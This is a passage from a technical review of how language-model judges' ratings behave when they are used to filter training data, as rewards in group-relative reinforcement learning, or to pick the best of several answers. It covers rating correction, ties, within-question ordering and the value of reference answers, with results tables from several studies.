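To estimate the matrix, DS2 assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours, measured by their embeddings, have the same true level. It therefore attributes any disagreement between their ratings to the judge. In a simple case with two levels, where half the examples are truly good and the judge errs 20% of the time in either direction, two neighbours get the same rating with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A developer who sees 68% agreement and knows that the judge is right more often than wrong can infer the 20% error rate. With six levels, DS2 counts how often each combination of ratings occurs among single examples, pairs and triples, then solves for the matrix and the true share of examples at each level.

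The matrix describes the whole dataset and doesn't identify which ratings are wrong, so DS2 first estimates how many are. Suppose 10% of examples are rated 5, 9% should be, and the judge gives a 5 to 80% of the examples that deserve it. The chance that a rating of 5 is correct is then 0.80 × 0.09 / 0.10, or 72%, so about 280 of every 1,000 examples rated 5 should be wrong. DS2 picks the 280 whose ratings agree least with those of their neighbours and changes each to the rating most common among its neighbours. Because many ratings are 3, this could lower the ratings of too many good examples, so DS2 keeps only the corrections with high enough confidence.

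Finally, DS2 sorts the examples by corrected rating and, within each level, by how far they lie from their neighbours. A six-level scale produces many ties, which this rule breaks in favour of unusual examples.

Pang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and trained Llama-3.1-8B. Random selection averaged 57.4% over five benchmarks and the full pool 57.7%. The table shows the averages for selection by rating, using three different judges:

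| Judge | Ratings only | Ratings and diversity | Corrected ratings and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Selecting by ratings alone, as AlpaGasus does, beat random selection by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Adding diversity gained another 1.1 to 2.1 points, and correcting the ratings gained 0.4 to 1.2. Diversity helped more than correction with every judge. Between 46% and 81% of DS2's lead over random selection came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With 1,000 examples, DS2's selections beat LIMA, a human-curated set of the same size, in five of six comparisons.

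DS2 can reduce random error in ratings, but it misses a bias that similar examples share. It uses one matrix for all examples, which assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every topic. It also assumes that the judge's mistakes on neighbouring examples are unrelated. The neighbours of a medical example, for instance, are mostly medical too. If a judge overrates everything about medicine by one level, their ratings will agree and DS2 will treat them as correct.

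Neighbours can also differ in true quality. For example, a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit have nearly the same embedding. Pang and colleagues accept that the assumption sometimes fails. They argue that their ratings cover rarity and informativeness as well as correctness, and that a few exceptions have little effect when averaged over the whole pool. This argument is weaker for mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an example useless.

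### Ratings against random selection and length

A random sample requires no scoring and preserves the variety of the pool, which makes it hard to beat. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that popular ways of selecting instruction data often failed to beat random sampling consistently, and that selection could cost more than training on the full dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found similar results for methods in which the model scores its own data, using two datasets with millions of examples. On those datasets, choosing longer examples worked better than using more elaborate measures of quality.

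Selecting the longest examples did badly in Pang and colleagues' tests, averaging 50.4%, mainly because of TydiQA, a multilingual benchmark on which it scored 23.0% against 61.1% for random selection. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 57.2%, slightly above the 56.5% for random selection.

How length is measured also matters. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples by four simple measures, divided each ordering into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on each part. The most reliable measure was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. Total length was a poor guide because many of the longest examples had long prompts and short answers. The advantage was clear in perplexity, but a judge's scores for the students' answers overlapped heavily.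 The study did not test selecting data by rating, so it provides only a simple baseline for that method.

Two studies make that comparison for reasoning data. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected 33 solutions to each of 5,000 maths problems, three from each of 11 teachers, and trained five students on one solution per problem. In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a pool of the same size and structure but trained three students, on either one or three solutions per problem. The table gives the difference from random selection on maths tests, in percentage points.

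| Study | Student | Solutions kept per problem | Highest rated by a judge | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-3-14B | 1 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | +3.5 | +5.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | +6.1 | −0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B | 1 | +5.2 | −2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 1 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
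| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | +1.0 | −4.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 3 | +0.8 | −3.9 |

The judge's choice beat random selection in all 11 rows, while choosing the longest solutions usually did worse than random. But the margins are small. Scores from repeated runs of the same trained student typically varied by 2 to 4 points on a single test, and training adds variation that Yu and colleagues did not measure.

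They also tested science questions from GPQA, where students trained on the judge's selection scored lower than those trained on a random selection in five of six settings, by up to 11.5 points. When GPQA is included in the average across tests, the judge's selection did worse than random in four of the six. But the GPQA result is hard to interpret, because a question counted as correct if any of five attempts was right. GPQA questions have four options, so if the students saw them, five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, which is higher than any student scored.

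The two studies' results also conflict on which teachers are good for Qwen-2.5-7B. Solutions from two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus produced the three weakest students in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the same three teachers were among the best in Yu and colleagues' test on AMC competition problems. Different tests may explain part of this, but the value of a solution evidently depends on how the student trains and what it has to do afterwards. A judge that favours certain teachers could therefore look useful in one study but not the other.

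Results from other kinds of data are mixed too. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat performed better when trained on data chosen by DeepSeek-V3 than on random data, although random selection caught up at some intermediate sizes. But in the study of code samples, GPT-4o's ratings were almost unrelated to each sample's estimated influence on the student.

Very selective filters can make results worse. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. The larger pool raises i from 2.06 to about 3.2, so the formula predicts a gain more than 50% larger. But when they selected the examples that the base model predicted least well, the average score fell from 34.2% with the smaller pool to 30.4% with the larger one. Balanced random selection scored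 about 41% to 42%. Text can be hard to predict because it is instructive or because it is garbled, and a larger pool contains more extreme cases of both. Selecting examples similar to sample questions from the target task did benefit from the larger pool, improving from 46.4% to 50.5%. None of the methods used a judge's ratings, but the problem with hard-to-predict text could affect any score used to select extreme examples.

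### Good examples that make a poor set

The selection formula averages the quality of separate examples, but a student learns from the whole set. If the ten best-rated examples in a pool all explain the same theorem, nine of them add little. A judge that sees one example at a time will still rate all ten highly. Ties can help here, because they let the developer choose for variety without accepting a lower rating. DS2 does this by using diversity to choose among examples at the same rating level. DEITA, an earlier method, rates examples for quality and complexity and skips any that are too similar to those already chosen.

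Filtering leaves less text, so the student sees the same text more often when training is long. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested this trade-off between quality and repetition on German web text, with 350-million-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of training. A filter for educational quality left so little text that the student saw it 3.2 times on average. After instruction training, this student still answered 161 of 1,000 questions correctly according to one judge and 88 according to the strictest, compared with 100 and 50 for a student trained on unrepeated random text.

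Filtering can improve one ability but hurt another by reducing the data's variety, as FineWeb-Edu's perplexities show. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found a similar pattern with subsets containing 10% of the data. Data chosen by DEITA did better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while data chosen by IFD, which measures how much an instruction helps the model predict its answer, did better on a test of open-ended instructions. Filtering helped in both cases, and nearly all the subsets beat the full dataset.

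Difficulty is a third problem, because a solution gets the same rating whichever student trains on it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.1% of the test problems and Qwen-3-8B solved 82.5%. The 14-billion-parameter student reached higher accuracy with DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher (77.1% against 74.6%), but the 3-billion-parameter student did better with Qwen-3-8B (34.2% against 29.6%). Across the 11 teachers, the judge's average rating of a teacher's solutions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the student's later accuracy, about the same as the solutions' average length did (0.53).

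Yang and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the student. For each token in a solution, they take its rank by the student's probabilities and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the student's probability for it. The score is the sum of the ranks, each capped at 100, divided by the sum of the surprisals. Lower is better, so the measure favours solutions whose tokens have a low probability under the student but still rank near the top. A token the student already predicts, with a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1, has a ratio of 9.5. One that is too unfamiliar, with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank of 500, has a ratio of 10.9. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is still the student's second choice has a ratio of 0.87.

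Its correlation with later accuracy was 0.86, and using it to choose solutions beat using the judge's rating by 1.4 to 5.2 points. Yu and colleagues used a different student-based measure, which estimates how quickly training on a solution would reduce the student's errors. Choosing solutions with this measure beat the judge's choice by 2.5 to 9.7 points on the maths tests. Both measures require the student's probabilities, which are always available to a developer training the student, even when the teacher returns only text.

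## Ties when ratings serve as rewards or pick the best answer

A filter compares examples from across a whole dataset, while group-relative training and best-of-several selection compare only answers to the same question. Those answers often come from one student and resemble each other, so a judge is more likely to give them the same rating.

### Three groups of eight ratings

Suppose a student model writes eight answers to a question, and the judge's ratings from 0 to 9 serve directly as rewards. If all the answers get the same rating, such as 8, every advantage is zero.

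Now suppose seven get an 8 and one gets a 7. The mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is

√((7 × 0.125² + 0.875²) / 8) = 0.331.

The answer rated 7 has an advantage of −0.875 / 0.331, or −2.65, and the others have +0.38 each.

Finally, if seven answers get a 9 and one gets a 0, the mean is again 7.875, but the standard deviation is 2.976. The answer rated 0 has an advantage of −7.875 / 2.976, which is also −2.65. If the judge mistakenly rates one answer a point below the others, training therefore pushes the student away from it as strongly as from an answer that failed completely.

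When one of n answers gets a lower rating and the rest tie, the lower-rated answer's advantage is −√(n − 1), whatever the two ratings are. This assumes that the software divides by n when it computes the standard deviation, as in the formula in *FairJudge* (2026). With eight answers, the advantage is −2.65, or −2.47 if the software divides by n − 1 instead.

In any group that isn't completely tied, the squared advantages average 1, so a group whose ratings differ only through random error has the same total weight as one with real differences. Such groups can be common. Suppose eight equally good answers all deserve exactly an 8, and the judge's estimate varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 before rounding. Each answer gets an 8 with a probability of 0.683, so all eight get an 8 in only 5% of such groups, and the student trains on noise in the other 95%. With a standard deviation of 0.2,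 the student trains on noise in about 10% of groups.

*ArenaRL* (2026) argues that the problem grows as a student improves. The student's answers become similar in quality, the spread of their ratings shrinks, and dividing by that smaller spread turns the judge's random error into the main training signal. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same effect in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images.

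*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the effect of a judge's error depends on how large it is relative to the real differences within the group. With the random error that Yagubyan measured, a judge's reliability is 0.92 when the standard deviation of the answers' true quality is 2 points but only 0.20 when it is 0.3 points, even though the advantages are equally large in both cases.

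A longer scale reduces ties, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can then magnify small gaps more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards of 0 and 1 with fractional rewards. With eight answers and 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer differs from the rest and 0.50 if the group splits evenly, so the divisor varies by at most a factor of 1.51 across untied groups. On a scale from 0 to 9, the standard deviation of an untied group ranges from 0.33 to 4.5, a factor of 13.6. With 100 levels, the factor is 150.

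Li, Jiang and colleagues give the example of film recommendations, where a model's reward could be the share of people who suggested the film it recommends. If only one of 40 people named a film, recommending it gets a reward of 1/40. If every other answer in the group gets zero, that recommendation has the same advantage as a film that all 40 people named would have in its place. They describe this as a worst case. One training run with fractional rewards broke down after about 850 steps. In another, with a different student model and controls on the length of the lists, fractional rewards did about as well as 0/1 rewards.

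### Leaving out tied groups or the division

Dropping uniform groups, as Olmo 3's developers do, makes room in the batch for groups that provide a signal. But the student has already written the dropped answers and the judge has already rated them, so most of the compute has already been used.

Ties can waste a large share of the sampled answers. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as the student increasingly got all or none of its attempts at a question right. To get one group of answers with differing rewards, a developer must sample about 1.7 questions when that share is 40% and about 3.2 when it is 69%.

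Dropping uniform groups does nothing about magnified slips, since a group with seven 8s and one 7 isn't uniform. Leaving out the division does. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets beside the standard formula, uses only

A = R − mean.

A developer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The table shows the odd answer's advantage when the three groups above form one batch of 24 ratings, which has a standard deviation of 1.73.

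| Ratings | Divided by the group's standard deviation | No division | Divided by the batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 8s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 8s, one 7 | −2.65 | −0.88 | −0.51 |
| Seven 9s, one 0 | −2.65 | −7.88 | −4.55 |

Either change makes the failure count nine times as much as the slip. Random error remains within each group, but groups with small gaps now influence the student less. Without any division, the size of the updates also depends on the rating scale. Ratings from 0 to 99 produce updates eleven times as large as equivalent ratings from 0 to 9, unless the developer rescales them.

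Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation matters most in small groups. With two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference, so ratings of 8 and 7 become +1 and −1, as do ratings of 9 and 0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives this as one reason for leaving out the division. In its experiment on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international opinion surveys, dividing made no clear difference with two answers per group and slightly worsened the result with four.

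Li, Jiang and colleagues compared group and batch scaling in ten settings with 0/1 rewards. They measured the share of people's suggested titles that appeared in the model's top 20. Group scaling scored higher in six settings, and the gap never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. Their factor of 1.51 predicts a small difference for such rewards, but not for ratings with ten levels.

### True-or-false verdicts against ratings from 0 to 10

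If ties waste training signal, students should learn more from a judge that gives finer ratings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing ratings with true-or-false verdicts on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge assessed one criterion at a time, and the reward was the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights.

The students were two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. After training, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each student's answers against the criteria, and its scores stand in for true quality. Students trained on medicine were tested on HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and those trained on science were tested on ResearchQA and RaR-Science. Each cell gives two average scores in per cent,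 the first after training with true-or-false verdicts and the second after training with ratings.

| Student | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 → 13.9 | 26.6 → 25.5 | 37.1 → 40.0 | 30.2 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.8 → 16.4 | 28.0 → 28.5 | 38.3 → 40.2 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 → 25.2 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 51.6 → 50.5 |
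| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1 → 26.9 | 32.1 → 32.6 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 52.2 → 52.0 |

Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons: seven of eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B. The average gains were 1.1 and 0.35 points, respectively.

Most of these margins are small. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the gap is no larger than the larger of the two standard deviations between repeated runs. Of the other five, four favour ratings and one favours true or false. The two tests in each subject also used the same trained students, so the seven wins out of eight come from only four pairs of training set-ups. When the student and judge both had 7 billion parameters, ratings did better on three of four tests, by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

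The true-or-false judge also gave its explanation before its verdict, while the prompt for ratings put the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found separately that true-or-false judges usually trained better students when the verdict came first. When compared with those students, the ones trained on GPT-OSS-20B's ratings still win seven of eight comparisons, but the ones trained on Qwen2.5-3B's ratings lose all eight. The few wins for ratings from Qwen2.5-3B, the weaker judge, may therefore have come from the order of the output.

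The reward adds up many verdicts, so it can take more than two values even when each verdict is true or false. With ten equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow 11 different totals, and ratings on an eleven-level scale allow 101. The true-or-false rewards tied for 26% to 38% of pairs of answers, but only 2.6% to 8.4% of groups had the same reward for every answer. Ratings reduced the ties in all eight combinations of student, judge and subject, and reduced the number of uniform groups in seven.

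Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer ties explain the better students, but their other experiments weaken this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B gave Qwen3-1.7B true-or-false verdicts on medicine without explanation, ties rose from 35% to 69% of pairs and uniform groups from 6% to 39%. The student's scores barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.2% on HealthBench and from 32.1% to 32.3% on RaR-Medicine. When Qwen2.5-3B assessed all the science criteria in a single call, uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 34% for the same student, and its scores fell by 1.1 and 2.2 points. The tie figures cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, so they may not represent all of training.

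The ratings weren't consistently more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts either. In all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings agreed less with three stronger models than the verdicts did. With Qwen2.5-3B, they agreed more in three of four. But agreement was measured differently for the two formats. A verdict either matches the majority of the three models or doesn't, while a rating one point away from their average counts as 90% agreement. Ratings were also more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but the same lenient measure favours them there.

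### Judges that give almost everything full marks

A scale can have many levels and still produce ties if the judge uses only one of them. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, show what this does to a reward that combines a judge's score with test results. In their method, a student writes a plan for solving a programming problem, and a second model, which training doesn't change, turns the plan into a program. The reward is

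R = 0.5 × X + 0.5 × s × u,

where X is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, s is a quality score for the plan from 0 to 1, and u is the estimated gain in the second model's success rate from having the plan.

Suppose s has the same value c for every plan in a group. Let q be the success rate with a given plan and q₀ the rate without one. The average reward over many runs is then

0.5q + 0.5c(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀.

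All plans for a problem share the last term, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The factor 0.5(1 + c) is positive, so it can't change the order, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Whether c is 0.2 or 1, the plans are ranked by q alone, as they would be without the judge.

Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score plans from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed, which gives 101 possible scores. It gave a 10 to 573 of 600 plans, or 95.5%. At that rate, if the scores were independent, all eight answers in a group would tie at 10 69% of the time.

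Students trained with this judge solved 51.5% of programming problems on average, compared with 52.3% for students rewarded only for passing tests and 54.9% for students trained with a reward model in place of the judge. Han and colleagues trained the reward model on sets of solutions to the same problem, one good and the others with deliberate errors. In held-out mathematics sets, it scored the good solution above a flawed one in 99% of pairs, though natural mistakes may be harder to spot than deliberate ones.

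According to the lemma, a constant judge should do as well as test results alone. It did slightly worse, by about nine problems out of some 1,200, which could be chance. Han and colleagues also state that the result holds approximately when scores are nearly constant, but this fails in some groups. Suppose all eight plans lead to programs that pass and each has an estimated gain of 0.5, but seven get a quality score of 1.0 and one gets 0.9. The rewards are 0.75 for the seven and 0.725 for the other. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the lower-scored plan an advantage of −2.65, whereas it would be zero if all the scores were equal.

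*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses a related problem with rewards that add up several criteria. A criterion whose scores bunch together has little effect on the total. For example, a text-similarity measure can score both an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten above 0.9. The method stretches each criterion's scores within a group of answers before adding them, but keeps the group on the same side of the pass mark. Otherwise, the best of eight failing answers could get full credit.

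Comparing each answer with a fixed reference can also produce tied scores. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, tried and abandoned two scoring methods. In the first, a judge scored each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and about half the scores came out close to 1. In the second, the judge compared the student's reports with a teacher's, giving 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. The early student lost nearly every comparison, so almost all its scores were 0.

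### Order within a question

Developers often check a judge by correlating its ratings with trusted scores over a whole test set. A judge can pass this check and still be useless for group-relative training. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve a 9 and an 8, but the judge gives them an 8 and a 9. Two answers to a hard question deserve a 4 and a 3, but get a 3 and a 4. The correlation over all four answers is 0.92, because the judge rates both answers to the easy question above both answers to the hard one. But it reverses the order within each question, so every advantage has the wrong sign.

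Group-relative training and best-of-several selection depend only on how ratings differ among answers to the same question. Filtering a mixed dataset by a threshold also depends on each question's average rating, so the same judge can be adequate for filtering and poor for reinforcement learning.

In Landesberg's study of best-of-four selection, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 within questions. The judge, GPT-5, scored the answers from 0 to 100 at a temperature of 0, and reference scores supplied with the data stood in for true quality. The overall correlation could be higher because differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

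Two measures describe the quality of the resulting choices. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the answer with the highest reference score. Recovery is

(quality of the chosen answer − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality),

with each term averaged over all questions. It is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the average is 0.7425, so picking the second best gives −27%, slightly worse than picking at random. GPT-5, whose recovery was 21%, had a top-1 accuracy of 31.6%, where random choice would get about 25%.

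The judge used only about 20 of the scale's 101 levels, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same question tied. It agreed with the reference scores on 67.6% of the untied pairs, or 55.2% of all pairs if each tie counts as half right.

The study's own calculation casts doubt on Landesberg's claim that the 20 values cause much of the loss. With the judge's error held fixed, recovery was 57.6% for continuous scores, 57.3% with 100 levels, 54.9% with 20, 51.1% with ten and 40.8% with five. Twenty well-used levels would therefore lower recovery by less than 3 percentage points. The ties probably come from the judge giving similar answers the same few scores, which a scale with more levels wouldn't prevent.

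The loss from ten levels is still larger than the rounding formulas suggest. Ten equal bins retain 99% of the variance when quality covers the whole scale, but answers to one question cover less of it. Only 26% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay within questions, so the standard deviation within questions was about half the overall standard deviation (√0.26 = 0.51). Ten levels therefore separate answers to one question roughly as finely as five levels would separate answers that cover the whole scale.

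Five other judges, tested on 500 of the questions, show the same gap between the two correlations:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within questions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery is within 6 points of the within-question correlation, while the overall correlation is 11 to 23 points higher than recovery. Adjusting the scores can widen that gap. When Landesberg fitted an order-preserving correction to the judges' scores, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average but recovery didn't improve.

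Including obviously bad answers in the test also makes a judge look better than it is. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per question raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

Direct comparisons recovered much of the order lost when scores tied. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied 59.8% of the time, but it called a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. Switching from scores to direct comparisons raised accuracy, counting ties as half correct, from 60.5% to 80.6%, and recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores differed, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

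The gain did not appear in a stricter test with four answers and all six possible comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery over 100 questions was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, which used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery over 40 questions was 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. Its recovery with scores was only 21.0% in the main experiment, so the small test must have differed in more than the method, and Landesberg doesn't explain how.

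Averaging repeated scores broke many ties but only slightly improved the choice of answer. In a test on 500 questions, answers tied for the highest score in 99% of cases when each was scored once and in 29% when five scores were averaged. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when their scores were close reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per question instead of 20.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with scores from 0 to 100. The answers their judges chose beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points when choosing from four answers and 17.2 when choosing from 40. But these judges were given the final grader's criteria for each question.

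Landesberg's experiment closest to a training group is a pilot in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four answers to each of 24 questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70 overall and 0.29 within questions. GPT-4.1-mini gave tied scores to 69% of answer pairs, and its recovery was 2.2%, though 24 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

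## When ratings follow true quality

The choice of task affects a model's agreement with people much more than the choice of scale does. In Li and colleagues' comparison of three scales, the scale changed agreement by less than 0.05. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models repeat judgements that people had made on 20 datasets. The human judgements stand in for true quality here. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation with them of 0.82 on solutions to school maths problems and 0.17 on a set of Chinese-to-English translations.

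### Checkable answers and open-ended quality

Judges are most accurate when they can compare a reply with a known correct answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with access to the correct answers labelled replies to factual questions, and a human annotator labelled a sample of the same replies. The two agreed on 98.0% of the sampled replies to questions with one answer and 99.3% of those to questions with several.

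Agreement was lower on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where the judge and human raters gave the same verdict on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Most of the judge's errors came from being too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, including some that were right but vague, and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. Training a student on such verdicts would seldom reward a wrong answer, but using them as a filter would discard many good examples.

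Even people often disagree about the exact score for open-ended work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the best language-model judge matched the reference score exactly 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for human raters.

The table gives some of GPT-4o's rank correlations from Bavaresco and colleagues' study. The last column shows how closely a single person's ratings followed the combined human ratings, where several people rated each item.

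| What was rated | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to school maths problems | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English-to-German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversation (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Conversation (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| English-to-German translations, 2023 | 0.22 | – |

These differences depend on more than whether an answer is checkable. Recipes have no single right answer, yet GPT-4o followed the combined ratings more closely than one person did. Its correlation on English-to-German translation was 0.63 for the 2020 dataset but only 0.22 for the 2023 one, perhaps because the newer translations were more alike in quality.

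These are 2024 models, and newer ones should do better on many of the tasks. But current judges still make mistakes on benchmarks where the best answer is known, as GPT-5.4 did on RewardBench 2 in Lail and Markham's tests. JudgeBench also tests whether a judge can pick the better answer, without rewarding a preference for style. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes it as pairing responses that differ in correctness.

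How closely models' ratings appear to follow true quality also depends on whose ratings stand in for it. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded datasets, all the models they studied agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but they did not test this.

Other models' verdicts are an imperfect stand-in for true quality because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 cases in which a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, gave the wrong verdict on a medical answer. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of stronger models, which can therefore count shared errors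 as correct.

### Questions that the judge can't answer

A judge without a reference answer has to work out for itself what is correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and 40 maths and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and these verdicts stood in for true quality.

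Five of the models then judged the answers in three ways: without a reference answer, with one they had written themselves, and with a correct one that a person had written or corrected. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like Krippendorff's alpha. The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

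| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
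| Yi-1.5-34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judge had got wrong, agreement (kappa) without a reference was at most 0.18, not far above chance. A human reference raised it to between 0.56 and 0.81. Comparisons within a row are safest because they use the same answers. Different rows use different questions, and kappa also depends on the share of correct answers.

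Zheng and colleagues found that their judge missed fewer wrong answers after solving the problem itself. Solving the problem first did not help GPT-4o on questions it couldn't solve. When it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to such questions, using its own solution as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while using a human reference raised it to 0.83.

A reference has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human references that the researchers had edited to contain a mistake. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied as references for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

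Judges don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and found that judges often failed to grade by the new reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. This can protect against a mistaken reference, but it is harmful when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong or outdated.

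For distillation, the danger is greatest on the hardest problems, because a teacher that can't solve a problem is also a poor judge of the student's attempts. OVD's printed algorithm avoids much of it in mathematics by checking every final answer against a reference answer, but developers who use ratings because they have no reference answers can't make this check.

### Sources and references

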